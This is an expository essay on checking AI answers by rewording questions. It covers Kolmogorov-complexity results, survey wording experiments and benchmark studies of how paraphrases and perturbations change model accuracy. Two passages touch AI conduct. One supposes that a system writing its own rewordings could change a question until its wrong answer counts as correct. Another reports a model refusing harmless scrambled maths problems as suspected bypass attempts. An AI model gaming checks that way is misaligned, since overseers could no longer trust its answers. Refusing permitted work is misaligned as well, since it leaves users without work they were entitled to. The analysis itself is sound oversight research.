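Another approach is to choose μ so that C is finite for every set of queries a program could generate. The universal distribution has this property. It gives a string x the probability 2^(−K(x)), where K(x), the string's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a million zeros, so that string almost certainly has a much higher probability than a string of a million random digits.

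According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, no computable distribution gives any string more than about 2ᵏ times its universal probability, where k is the length of the shortest program for that distribution. So C is finite but not small. A 10-bit program gives a factor of about 1,000, which is too much when ε is 0.1 per cent. If the queries reveal the original question, the program must also contain that question, which can add 200 bits for a question of 100 characters.

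Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that if a program stops on every input, its average running time under the universal distribution matches its worst-case running time up to a constant factor. For example, Quicksort, a common sorting algorithm, takes on the order of n log n steps for n items in random order, but on the order of n² in the worst case. The worst lists are typically already sorted or nearly so. These have short descriptions, so the universal distribution gives them a lot of weight, and the average under it is also on the order of n².

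The proof relies on the worst input always having a short description, "the first input of length n on which this program is slowest". Li and Vitanyi define a distribution that, for each length, puts all its weight on that input. The universal distribution must give the input at least a fixed fraction of that weight, so the average running time is at least that fraction of the worst. A program that is fast on average under the universal distribution is therefore fast on every input, up to a constant factor. Without using algebra, this argument provides the step from average case to worst case for running time that a random self-reduction provides for errors.

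Li and Vitanyi's theorem covers running time and other resources such as memory. *Average-Case Complexity* gives a version for errors, using the same distribution restricted to one input length at a time. If a fast program answers yes/no questions and errs with probability at most 1/n³ on inputs of length n, then it makes only finitely many errors. If it erred on any input of length n, the first such input would also have a short description, and for large n that input alone would have probability greater than 1/n³.

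This version requires the correct answers to be computable, because finding the first error means comparing the program's answers with the correct ones. No known program answers every English question correctly. The allowed error rate is also very small, one in a billion for inputs of 1,000 bits. The description of the first error also has to include the program being tested. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the small models that Scheibner and colleagues used, has 1.23 billion parameters. Unless a much shorter program could reproduce them, the description would be billions of bits long, and each bit halves the probability that the proof can assign to the error. The theorem would then apply only to questions far longer than anyone could write.

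### Why an uncomputable distribution doesn't help in practice

No program can compute K(x) for every string, because a shorter program for x may still be running and no method can always tell whether it will finish. One can sample by feeding random bits to a general-purpose computer and recording what it prints, but some of the random programs never stop, and the user can't know when to give up. So a developer couldn't train a system on this distribution or measure its error rate there. Most of the output also wouldn't be English.

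Replacing it with a distribution that can be computed efficiently weakens the result. Miltersen (1990), in *The Complexity of Malign Ensembles*, studied distributions that make average running time equal to worst-case running time. He proved that no distribution whose probabilities are computable in polynomial time does this for all programs that take more than linear time.

In *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, Antunes and Fortnow (2005) consider only programs that print their string within a time limit. A user can sample from a distribution that covers the resulting one by picking a random short program, running it for the permitted number of steps and keeping the output if it has the right length. Under an assumption about the difficulty of certain problems, they proved a weaker guarantee for problems that are easy on average under every distribution a fast program can sample. The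 time needed to solve an input x grows at most exponentially with the difference in length between the shortest fast program for x and the shortest program of any speed. If the difference is small, x is easy, but x may still be hard if it has a short description that takes very long to unpack. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes a version that doesn't need the assumption.

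Researchers still don't know how much average-case success implies about the worst case. In 2021 Shuichi Hirahara proved a result about the polynomial hierarchy, a large class of problems that includes all those whose solutions are quick to check. If every problem in this class is easy on average, then each has an algorithm that takes at most 2^(O(n/log n)) steps on every input of length n, which is only slightly better than exponential time. In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that improving this bound to polynomial time is equivalent to solving a problem about estimating time-limited Kolmogorov complexity. These results assume success on every distribution that a fast program can sample, whereas the developer of an AI system usually knows its error rate on only a few.

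## Reworded survey questions: whether two wordings ask the same thing

Nobody can yet say how closely a set of randomly generated English questions matches the questions used to test an AI system. People who want to check a chatbot's answer therefore usually reword their own question. The second answer is useful only if both questions have the same correct answer. Survey researchers have been testing that condition since the 1940s to learn whether a result reflects public opinion or the wording of the questionnaire.

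### Forbidding and not allowing

Survey researchers typically compare two wordings with a split-ballot experiment. They divide a sample at random and give each half a different wording. The two halves should hold the same opinions on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

Donald Rugg published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1941. He asked one group whether the government should allow public speeches against democracy, and another whether it should forbid them. According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 75 per cent opposed the speeches under the "allow" wording and 54 per cent under the "forbid" wording. Since the groups were alike, presumably at least 21 per cent of people would have wanted the government neither to allow the speeches nor to forbid them.

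Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, among others, later found the same asymmetry. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) review this work in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* and report that the asymmetry's size and direction vary across questions and studies. They cite a meta-analysis by Holleman in which the effect was large on average but varied so widely that some experiments should show the opposite effect.

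In twelve experiments, Dutch readers rated texts using thirteen pairs of opposite adjectives. For five pairs, readers were more likely to reject the negative description than to accept the positive one. For example, they rated a text as more personal when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was. The difference for that pair averaged 0.59 points on a scale of about seven points, but the standard deviation between studies was 0.81.

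Rugg's explanation, reproduced in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Hippler and Schwarz's *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (1986) attributes the gap to indifferent people, who favour neither a ban nor permission and so say no to both questions. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this account. Holleman's *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) reports that both wordings measure attitudes equally well, but that people with similar attitudes translate them into yes or no differently depending on the wording.

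### Welfare and assistance to the poor

A larger gap appears in views on public spending. Smith, in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), analysed an experiment in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. In 1984, 64.0 per cent said the country was spending too little on "assistance to the poor", but only 24.6 per cent said so about "welfare". In 1985 the figures were 64.7 and 19.3 per cent. Across the polls Smith compared, support for spending on the poor averaged 39 points higher than support for welfare. The 2010 survey still included both wordings, and the Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?* describes the same split.

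Smith tested whether the gap arises because "welfare" is a code word for race. Racial attitudes predicted support for spending about equally well under both wordings, so they can't account for the gap. He also tested whether "welfare" suggests waste. In 1984, people who opposed more welfare spending were more likely to call their taxes too high, whereas people who opposed more assistance to the poor were slightly less likely to. The link between welfare and taxes almost vanished in 1985, but Smith regards that year as an outlier because the link was significant in four of six surveys. He concluded that "welfare" brings to mind waste and bureaucracy, while "poor" mostly doesn't.

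"Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" aren't logically equivalent in the way that "forbid" and "not allow" seem to be. Someone could consistently want more help for the poor and less welfare, for example because they think welfare programmes help the wrong people. The experiment compares two wordings of the same question only if both phrases refer to the same programmes. *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption In Question Wording Experiments* examines this assumption.

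### Different meanings or mistakes

Lima is the capital of Peru regardless of how people answer a survey, but no such fact settles whether the government should allow certain speeches. Proposals for overseeing AI often use human judgement as the standard of correctness for such questions, so it matters whether people answer two wordings differently because the meanings differ or because they have made an error.

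If the right answer to a question is whatever people say in reply to that exact wording, wording effects aren't errors. "Forbid" and "allow" are then different questions that can't be substituted for each other, because their right answers differ. If each person instead has a single underlying view, some of the answers must be mistakes. Anyone who would say no to both of Rugg's questions would be wrong on at least one of them. The error rates for the two wordings would add up to at least 21 per cent, so at least one wording would have an error rate of 10.5 per cent or more.

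Taking the majority view of a group of judges sometimes hides this problem. Most of Rugg's respondents opposed the speeches under either wording, so an overseer who swapped "allow" for "forbid" and reversed the answer would reach the same verdict. The majority on spending does change, since most people said the country was spending too little on assistance to the poor, but most did not say so about welfare.

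Apparent errors can also be differences in interpretation. An influential study concluded that ordinary people reject the principle that a person can be obliged to do only what they are able to do. Clearer Thinking reports that when the philosopher Kyle Thompson had participants explain their answers, about 90 per cent accepted the principle. They had read the questions differently from the original researchers.

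Wording can even change what people believe. In the three experiments of *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 655 participants read arguments for and against genetically modified crops, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. Those asked about forbidding moved further from their initial opinion than those asked about allowing. If a human judge in a debate responds the same way, the wording of the question could affect the verdict even when the arguments are the same.

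The effect of a single wording change also depends on who is answering. In 1981 Schuman and Presser showed that adding the word "freedom" to a question made Americans more willing to allow a speech against religion. *Lack of Replication or Generalization?* (2022) reports new experiments with 23,370 people in eleven countries. The effect appeared again in the United States and in four of the other countries, and the paper attributes the variation between countries to cultural values.

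### Whether any two wordings mean the same

Some philosophers have argued that no two expressions have exactly the same meaning, which would rule out a perfect paraphrase. Nelson Goodman argued for this in 1949. "Vixen" and "female fox" apply to exactly the same animals, but the phrase "a vixen that is not a female fox" counts as a vixen-description and not as a female-fox-description. Goodman took this difference between the compound terms to show that "vixen" and "female fox" differ in meaning. The argument works for any pair of words, so he concluded that meanings can only be more or less alike.

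*A reconception of meaning* objects that Goodman's proof in effect quotes the words, even though it contains no quotation marks. If "vixen-description" is in effect about the word "vixen", the proof shows only that the two expressions are different expressions, which was not in dispute.

Benson Mates raised a different puzzle in 1950. Nobody doubts that whoever believes Fiona is a lawyer believes Fiona is a lawyer. But someone might well doubt that whoever believes Fiona is a lawyer believes Fiona is an attorney, even if "lawyer" and "attorney" are synonyms. Durand and Rattan (2022) list Alonzo Church, Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke among the philosophers who responded.

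According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church*, Church would reply that the two sentences are synonymous, even though they may not seem so, because their translations into a suitable language are synonymous. In a language with a single word for lawyers and attorneys, both become the same sentence. On this view, a person who seems to doubt the second sentence actually doubts a claim about English, that the word "attorney" applies to everyone the word "lawyer" applies to.

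In a 1951 essay, Quine questioned whether sameness of meaning is a clear idea at all. If "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms, then "All vixens are female foxes" is analytic, or true purely because of what its words mean. Quine argued that the usual explanations of "analytic" are circular because they already rely on synonymy or on something equally obscure. Terms that apply to the same things aren't necessarily synonyms, since "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals but mean different things. Paul Grice and Peter Strawson replied in 1956 that people who have learned to distinguish analytic sentences from others largely agree about new cases, which would be hard to explain if there were no distinction.

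In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine offered a substitute based on behaviour. Roughly, two sentences are alike for a speaker if the same experiences would lead the speaker to accept both or reject both. Rugg's experiment is close to a test of this, and his two wordings fail it for about a fifth of the public.

### Making do with the same answer

A random self-reduction needs less than Goodman or Mates demanded. The two questions have to be semantically equivalent, meaning that they have the same correct answer in every circumstance, or what philosophers call the same truth conditions. "Is Fiona a lawyer?" and "Is Fiona an attorney?" are equivalent if both words apply to the same people in every circumstance, even if Goodman was right about vixens. Quine could still ask which circumstances count as possible, but a checker who doubts that two wordings are equivalent can look for a case in which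 their correct answers differ.

This reply works for most plain questions about the world, but not for questions about what someone believes or knows. Suppose a bridge inspector believes the limit is 40 tonnes but doesn't know that a tonne is 1,000 kilograms. "Is the limit 40 tonnes?" and "Is the limit 40,000 kilograms?" always have the same answer, but "Does the inspector believe the limit is 40 tonnes?" and "Does the inspector believe the limit is 40,000 kilograms?" may not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* uses the example of Lois Lane, who believes things about Superman that she doesn't believe about Clark Kent. Suppes (1984), in *A Puzzle about Responses and Congruence of Meaning*, imagines a man who is quicker to agree that Cicero was bald than that Tully was, although both names refer to the same Roman. Replacing each phrase in a question with an equivalent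 one can therefore still change the answer.

Questions with false presuppositions cause a different problem. Psych Web's *Other problems with polls* describes how George Bishop asked people whether Congress should repeal "the 1975 public affairs act", which didn't exist. About a third gave an opinion for or against. An editor might reword the question as "Is there a 1975 Public Affairs Act that Congress should repeal?", to which the right answer is no. Philosophers of language disagree about whether the original question has the same answer. On Bertrand Russell's theory, a claim about "the act" includes the claim that there is one, so the answer to the original is also no. On Strawson's, the original has no answer, because there is no such act. Since the truth conditions are themselves disputed, they can't settle whether the rewording is exact.

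"Is the bridge old?" has no definite answer for bridges of some ages because "old" is vague. "Is the bridge more than fifty years old?" does have one, so making a vague question precise changes it. Replacing one vague word with another moves the borderline a little, and many small changes can add up to a large change in meaning. Vague words can also cover several ideas. Smith cites research in which people understood "big government" in four main ways, including as federal control and as bureaucracy. A rewording that picks one of these meanings preserves the question for only some readers.

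Legal classifications often have more than two categories. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models lean towards agreeing by asking about contract clauses in five forms. One form offers a choice between "valid" and "void", and another asks "Is this clause valid?" and counts "no" as "void". That works for a dataset with only two labels, but some contracts are voidable, meaning they bind both sides until one of them chooses to cancel. For such a contract, "no" is the right answer to "Is it void?", but a lawyer might not answer "Is it valid?" with a plain yes.

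Wording can also affect the law. In 2009 Swiss voters decided whether to ban the building of minarets. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* points out that the ballot could just as easily have asked whether to allow it. If the gap were as large as Rugg's, a ban that won 45 per cent of the vote under "forbid" would pass under "allow", with 66 per cent voting against allowing minarets.

### What linguists and annotators accept as a paraphrase

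Bhagat and Hovy (2013) note in *What Is a Paraphrase?* that linguists mostly accept approximate equivalence between paraphrases, rather than the strict equivalence required in logic. They quote the linguist Eve Clark's view that "Every two forms (in language) contrast in meaning." Bhagat and Hovy call sentences that convey approximately the same meaning in different words quasi-paraphrases, and list 25 ways of producing them.

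Several of these paraphrase methods can reverse the answer to a question. The quasi-paraphrases listed for "Google bought YouTube" include "Google must buy YouTube" and "Google is in talks to buy YouTube". Two annotators judged ten sentence pairs for almost every method. They accepted 95 per cent of the pairs made by substituting synonyms, 70 per cent of those made by changing the tense and 65 per cent of those made by replacing a word with its negated opposite, as in turning "not allow" into "forbid". Ten pairs per method is too few for precise figures, and the annotators were looking only for approximate equivalence.

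*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) set a stricter standard. It told native speakers to reject a paraphrase if it flipped a negation, changed a number, reversed a comparison, altered a modal word such as "must", or changed the tense in a way that mattered. "Google must buy YouTube" would fail this standard as a paraphrase of "Google bought YouTube", though it would pass in the other study.

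Recent studies have used language models to write paraphrases and people to check them. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four test sets, then used it and a second program to filter out rewordings that changed the meaning. Five annotators then checked about 1,250 pairs. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark about analysing scientific data, had three models reword questions written from templates, without such a strict filter, and its creators inspected 50 rewordings from each model. In *SPENCE* (2026), annotators compared 300 rewordings with the original database questions.

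| Study | Questions or paraphrasing model | Pairs | Share that checkers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 232 | 98.0% |
| Faghih and colleagues | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 460 | 96.9% |
| Faghih and colleagues | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 180 | 94.6% |
| Faghih and colleagues | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 380 | 92.4% |
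| *InfiniteScienceGym* | GPT-OSS 20B | 50 | 96% |
| *InfiniteScienceGym* | Qwen3 4B | 50 | 78% |
| *InfiniteScienceGym* | Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 62% |
| *SPENCE* | Database questions | 300 | more than 85% |

Errors can be hard to spot because the rewordings read well. The *InfiniteScienceGym* team rated between 94 and 100 per cent of the rewordings as fluent, including those of the least accurate model. One original question covers only measurements in which an oscillation dies out within 269.3 seconds. Qwen3 4B reworded this as cases where the oscillations "have not yet died out within 269.3 seconds", which is nearly the opposite. In another question, Gemma 3 27B left out the instruction to use a chi-square test.

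The annotators' agreement rose from 92.4 to about 97.7 per cent when Faghih and colleagues kept only the school mathematics paraphrases that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 accepted. Small error rates still matter when a user relies on many rewordings. If 7.6 per cent of rewordings change the meaning, independently of one another, nearly half of all sets of eight contain at least one that does.

In *SPENCE*, rewordings that heavily restructured a sentence preserved its meaning about as well as those that changed it lightly, so staying close to the original structure isn't a reliable way to preserve meaning. Rewording the answers to a question can also change their meaning. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, had a model reword every option in multiple-choice tests, and their software deletes any rewording of one option that matches a rewording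 of another.

Human checkers are not an exact standard either. Bhagat and Hovy's two annotators had an agreement score of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. More importantly, annotators judge only whether two questions seem to ask the same thing. Many would probably accept "Should the government forbid these speeches?" as the reverse of "Should the government allow them?", although the two produced answers 21 points apart. The error rate that checkers find can also overstate how often rewording changes the answer, because a yes/no question whose meaning has changed may still have the same answer by luck.

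### Adding the two kinds of error

Let δ(x) be the probability that a random rewording of question x has a different correct answer from x. Suppose the system answers the reworded question wrongly with probability at most ε. Using its answer for x fails only if the rewording changed the correct answer or the system got the reworded question wrong, so the probability of failure is at most ε + δ(x).

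If the system is wrong 1 per cent of the time on questions in their original form (ε) and the paraphraser changes the answer 4 per cent of the time (δ(x)), the bound on the error is 5 per cent. A user who asks one reworded English question instead of the original could therefore get a wrong answer up to five times as often. The reduction for 7x mod 101 has no δ, because its recovery rule is exact, and some rewritings in mathematics, such as relabelling the points of a graph, also keep the answer exactly.

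Voting over many rewordings helps if δ(x) is small. If each rewording independently leads to a wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven is wrong less than once in 100,000. But the studies in the table measure an average over many questions, and an average of 4 per cent could mean that δ(x) is 4 per cent for every question, or that it is 100 per cent for one question in 25 and zero for the rest. In the second case, voting does not help with the questions where δ(x) is 100 per cent. If δ(x) is 90 per cent for a yes/no question and the system answers every rewording correctly, a vote of eleven gives the right answer to the original about once in 3,400 attempts.

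If the average failure rate is 5 per cent, at most 10 per cent of questions can have a failure rate of 50 per cent or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. Voting corrects the errors on the rest. But the question an overseer cares about isn't a random draw from the test set, and it could be in that 10 per cent.

There is some reason to expect δ to depend on the type of question. The rewordings of short factual questions in the table were nearly all acceptable, while those of scientific questions with several numerical conditions often weren't. The studies used different models and filters, so the comparison is rough, but a rewording can drop or reverse more in a question with five conditions than in one about a capital city. Questions about safety often contain vague terms, presuppositions or legal language, which a rewording can also change. Holleman found that the effect of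 "forbid" and "allow" differs widely between questions, so even one fixed change of wording has no single δ.

Nor does average accuracy limit ε for a particular question, because rewordings stay close to the original, unlike queries spread over the whole domain.

A user who reads each rewording before relying on it can catch a missing condition or a reversed comparison, but not a pair of questions that only seem equivalent. Comparing the system's answers doesn't show whether the wordings are equivalent either. If the system answers yes to nine rewordings and no to two, the two may be its mistakes, or they may be the only rewordings that kept the original meaning. If the system also writes the rewordings, it has some control over δ(x), and it could change a question until an answer that was wrong for the original became correct for the new version.

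## Reworded benchmark problems: how rewrites move a model off its training distribution

When an AI system gives different answers to two wordings of a mathematical word problem, anyone can calculate the right answer to each version and tell whether the rewording changed the question or the system made a mistake. A fall in accuracy on such rewrites comes from the change in the system's input, not from a change in meaning.

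### Templates for school mathematics

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It builds on GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school math problems that need only basic arithmetic. Developers use GSM8K so widely that its test questions may have ended up in training data. *GSM-Symbolic* turns 100 of those questions into templates. Each template replaces the names and numbers with variables, lists the values they may take, and sets conditions, such as that the answer must be a whole number. A program fills in random values and calculates the new answer. The team drew 50 versions of each question, checked ten of them by hand, and reread any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

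They gave each of 25 language models eight worked examples and had it solve each problem step by step. In one further version they added two clauses to each problem, and in another they added one clause that did not affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | One irrelevant clause |
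|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the 50 new scores. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The longer problems are harder, so lower scores on them don't measure the effect of rewording. For example, the extra clauses in a problem about the price of a phone call add another price change and a discount on large bills.

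### Chance and larger numbers

Scores also varied between the 50 sets. Gemma2-9b's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that chance alone would produce such a spread. A model with a 79.1 per cent chance of solving each of 100 independent questions would have scores with a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, more than the 3.0 observed for Gemma2-9b.

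The original score is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 questions. When Ivanova's team allowed for this, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful because the published table gives the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B the same score on the new questions, and likewise for Llama 3 8B, although the two versions differ on the original questions by 17 points for Gemma and 13 for Llama. Taking one model from each family, the critics found weak evidence of a general decline.

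Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understood a question would solve either every renamed version of it or none. Gemma2-9b solved some renamed versions of a question and failed others.

Voting over rewordings has more chance of helping with such mixed results than with a model that fails every version, but the spread between sets suggests that it would help only a little. The standard deviation can be as low as 3.0 only if some templates are much harder for the model than others, since questions that it always solves or always fails add no variation. For example, the figures fit a model that solves 92 per cent of the versions of 82 templates and 20 per cent of the versions of the other 18. If rewordings that keep the answer behaved in the same way, a vote over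 many of them would be right on the 82 and wrong on the 18, so overall accuracy would rise only from 79 to 82 per cent. Other patterns fit too, but all of them include large differences between templates.

The new problems also have larger numbers. One original question concerns 62 toys, but its template draws a total between 100 and 500. Ivanova's team measured how often two small models made mistakes in addition and estimated that, on this question, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1 per cent of the time with the larger range and 86.6 per cent with a range that included the original total. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points.

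Arithmetic errors explain less of the drop for Gemma2-9b. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9 per cent of the equations in its answers were correct on the original benchmark and 98.3 per cent on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, that difference would account for about 2 points of the 7.9-point drop.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. Their statistical method gives each template its own difficulty, so that 50 versions of one question don't count as 50 unrelated questions. The accuracy of eight models changed significantly, but for four of them the change was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for the larger numbers. The test could still have missed a real drop of a few points, because a model that is right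 on 90 of 100 questions has a sampling error of about 3 points. For a user who needs an error rate of 1 per cent, a 3-point drop in accuracy would raise it to 4 per cent.

### A sentence that should make no difference

Performance dropped most when the added clause had no bearing on the answer. One problem says that Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Ivanova's team agreed that this effect was significant for all 25 models.

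A forum post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), suggests that many of these clauses change the question. The original set of problems with irrelevant clauses isn't public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for about 950 questions. With all of these included, accuracy dropped about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were irrelevant and kept only 117. For example, it rejected the clause that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could change his total. On the clauses it kept, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

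If this is right, much of the drop comes from δ, the chance that a rewrite changes the correct answer, rather than from ε, the system's own error rate. However, the judge was a language model, so it may have rejected the clauses that mislead language models. A second model applying the same test kept 36 per cent of the clauses instead of 12, though the drops on its selection were also indistinguishable from zero. The post defends subtracting unusually small fruit on the ground that nobody would mention their size for no reason, but most teachers would still mark the resulting answer of 185 as wrong.

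The kiwi problem also shows the limits of algebraic reductions for word problems. Its answer is three times Friday's number plus Saturday's, a polynomial of degree 1, so a user can recover the exact answer from versions of the problem with different numbers. Adding 5 to Friday's number and 3 to Saturday's gives a problem whose answer is 208. Adding 10 and 6 gives 226, and 2 × 208 − 226 = 190. This protects against a model that makes mistakes with particular numbers. But the story is the same in every query, so a model that always subtracts the small kiwis answers 203 and 221, and the user recovers 2 × 203 − 221 = 185. The user must also know that the answer is a polynomial in the numbers, which requires already understanding part of the solution.

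### Rare text and unusual formats

Researchers noticed before GSM-Symbolic that language models do worse on improbable text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common on the internet and most others are rare, though all are equally easy to undo. The models' errors were further from the correct text when the shift was rarer. GPT-4 sometimes produced a well-known saying, such as "We are what we repeatedly do", instead of the message. McCoy and colleagues explain that the less well a model has learned a task, the more its output depends on which sentences are common in general. Accuracy therefore depends on how probable the text of both the question and its correct answer is.

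A follow-up, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), sorted words into five groups by probability and encoded them with all 25 shifts. For most shifts, GPT-4 decoded no words correctly when asked directly, but it decoded about 32 per cent of them on average when the prompt demonstrated the decoding letter by letter.

Layout can matter as much as wording. According to Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that format changes that preserved meaning could shift accuracy on a single task by up to 76 points. Długosz and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B often gave no answer when the worked examples followed an unfamiliar layout.

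### Models from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent models perform much better under changes like these. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the word order, inserted "not not" before adjectives, or wrote the problem into a grid along a winding path. A short program can undo each alteration, so the answer never changes, and the prompt explained how to decode the problem when decoding was needed.

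On average, accuracy fell by 3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 47 per cent for Qwen3-30B and 53 per cent for Nemotron-7B, two smaller open models. All the models handled word substitutions fairly well, but the open models did badly on reversed text and grids. Even a strong model can be sensitive to the direction of the path. Gemini scored 99 per cent on the 2024 problems when the path ran along the rows and 65 per cent when it ran down the columns.

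Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52 per cent, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassify scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them. A refusal does less harm to a reduction than a wrong answer, because the user can see it and draw another query. But redrawing doesn't help if the model refuses every query of that type.

Golsefid applied milder changes to the same 100 school problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues used. The 4,473 tests include paraphrases, typing errors, new layouts and irrelevant sentences, in five grades of severity. The stronger of the four models, which included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled paraphrases, typing errors and layout changes well. GPT-4o-mini had trouble with added context that Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored, and all four models broke down when the added text contained conflicting instructions. Golsefid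 counts a model as breaking down only when its accuracy falls below 80 per cent of its baseline, so a model could drop from 95 to 77 per cent accuracy, making more than four times as many errors, without being counted.

Typing errors also lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older model, when it reasoned step by step. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), it solved 90 per cent of 100 sampled GSM8K problems with correct spelling and 70 per cent after typing errors swapped some of the letters.

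The drop in accuracy on altered problems has shrunk most for the largest models and for ordinary changes such as new names, wording and layouts. Smaller models still lose a lot of accuracy on altered text.

### Memorised originals, rarer wording or harder problems

There are three main explanations for a lower score on rewrites with known answers. The model may have seen the original questions in training, which inflated its score on them. The rewrite may be less common text, which the model handles less well even though the problem is no harder. Or the rewrite may be a harder problem, with larger numbers, more steps or a code to undo. The table shows the results to expect under each explanation if it were the only cause.

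| Comparison | Memorised originals | Rarer wording | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions, then paraphrases with the same numbers | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls or rises, depending on which wording is more common | No change |
| Original questions, then newly written ones of the same style and difficulty | Accuracy falls | No change | No change |
| Newly written questions in common wording, then in rare wording | No change | Accuracy falls | No change |
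| Original questions and versions with larger numbers, when the model may use a calculator | The gap remains | The gap remains | The gap shrinks |

The evidence suggests that all three occur. Golsefid cites a study that tested models on fresh problems resembling GSM8K and attributed part of the drop to memorisation. Memorisation would also explain why two small models did worse on paraphrased science questions in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025). But a language model wrote those paraphrases, and some may have changed the question.

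Memorisation can't be the only cause, because Faghih and colleagues found that rewording often turns a wrong answer into a right one. If models only repeated memorised answers, rewording would only make their answers worse. Some of these changes could be luck, though, since a model that is unsure will sometimes get one wording right and another wrong.

Długosz and colleagues used the calculator comparison on the eight models whose accuracy had changed. They asked each model to write a short program and then ran the program, so that the model did no arithmetic itself. The size of the numbers then had no significant effect on any of the eight. For one small model, phi-2, the gap between originals and new versions also disappeared, so arithmetic was probably the cause. For Gemma2-9b and Mathstral, the gap appeared only when the worked examples used the benchmark's standard wording, and larger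 numbers explained little or none of it. The only explanation they could find was that these two models were reproducing patterns from their training data.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses two kinds of rewrite. One paraphrases each question and keeps the answer, and the other edits the numbers so that the answer changes. A model that has memorised the original answer may still get the paraphrase right, but it will fail on the edited version. An automatic check confirms that each paraphrase keeps every number, but it would not catch a reversed condition.

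The altered competition problems separate the explanations less cleanly. Once a model has decoded the text, it has the exact original problem, so a memorised solution would still help. High scores on those problems show that a model can undo the scrambling, but not that it can solve a problem it has never seen.

### Measuring accuracy on the rewrites

Which explanation is right matters little for a reduction, because under each of them a model's accuracy on the original questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on the rewrites. Suppose a reduction needs three queries, all resembling the new versions in GSM-Symbolic. Phi-3.5-mini was wrong on 12 per cent of the original questions. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 36 per cent, which is below half, so a majority vote over repeated runs would work. But its error rate on the new versions was 17.9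 per cent, which raises the bound to 54 per cent, so a majority vote is no longer guaranteed to work. The factor C, which limits how much more likely a question may be as a query than in the original distribution, would allow for such a change, but nobody can calculate C for text.

The user therefore has to measure the error rate again, on rewrites made by the same procedure the reduction will use. Where templates exist, this takes little work because a program supplies the right answers. For most English questions, people would have to check the answers by hand.

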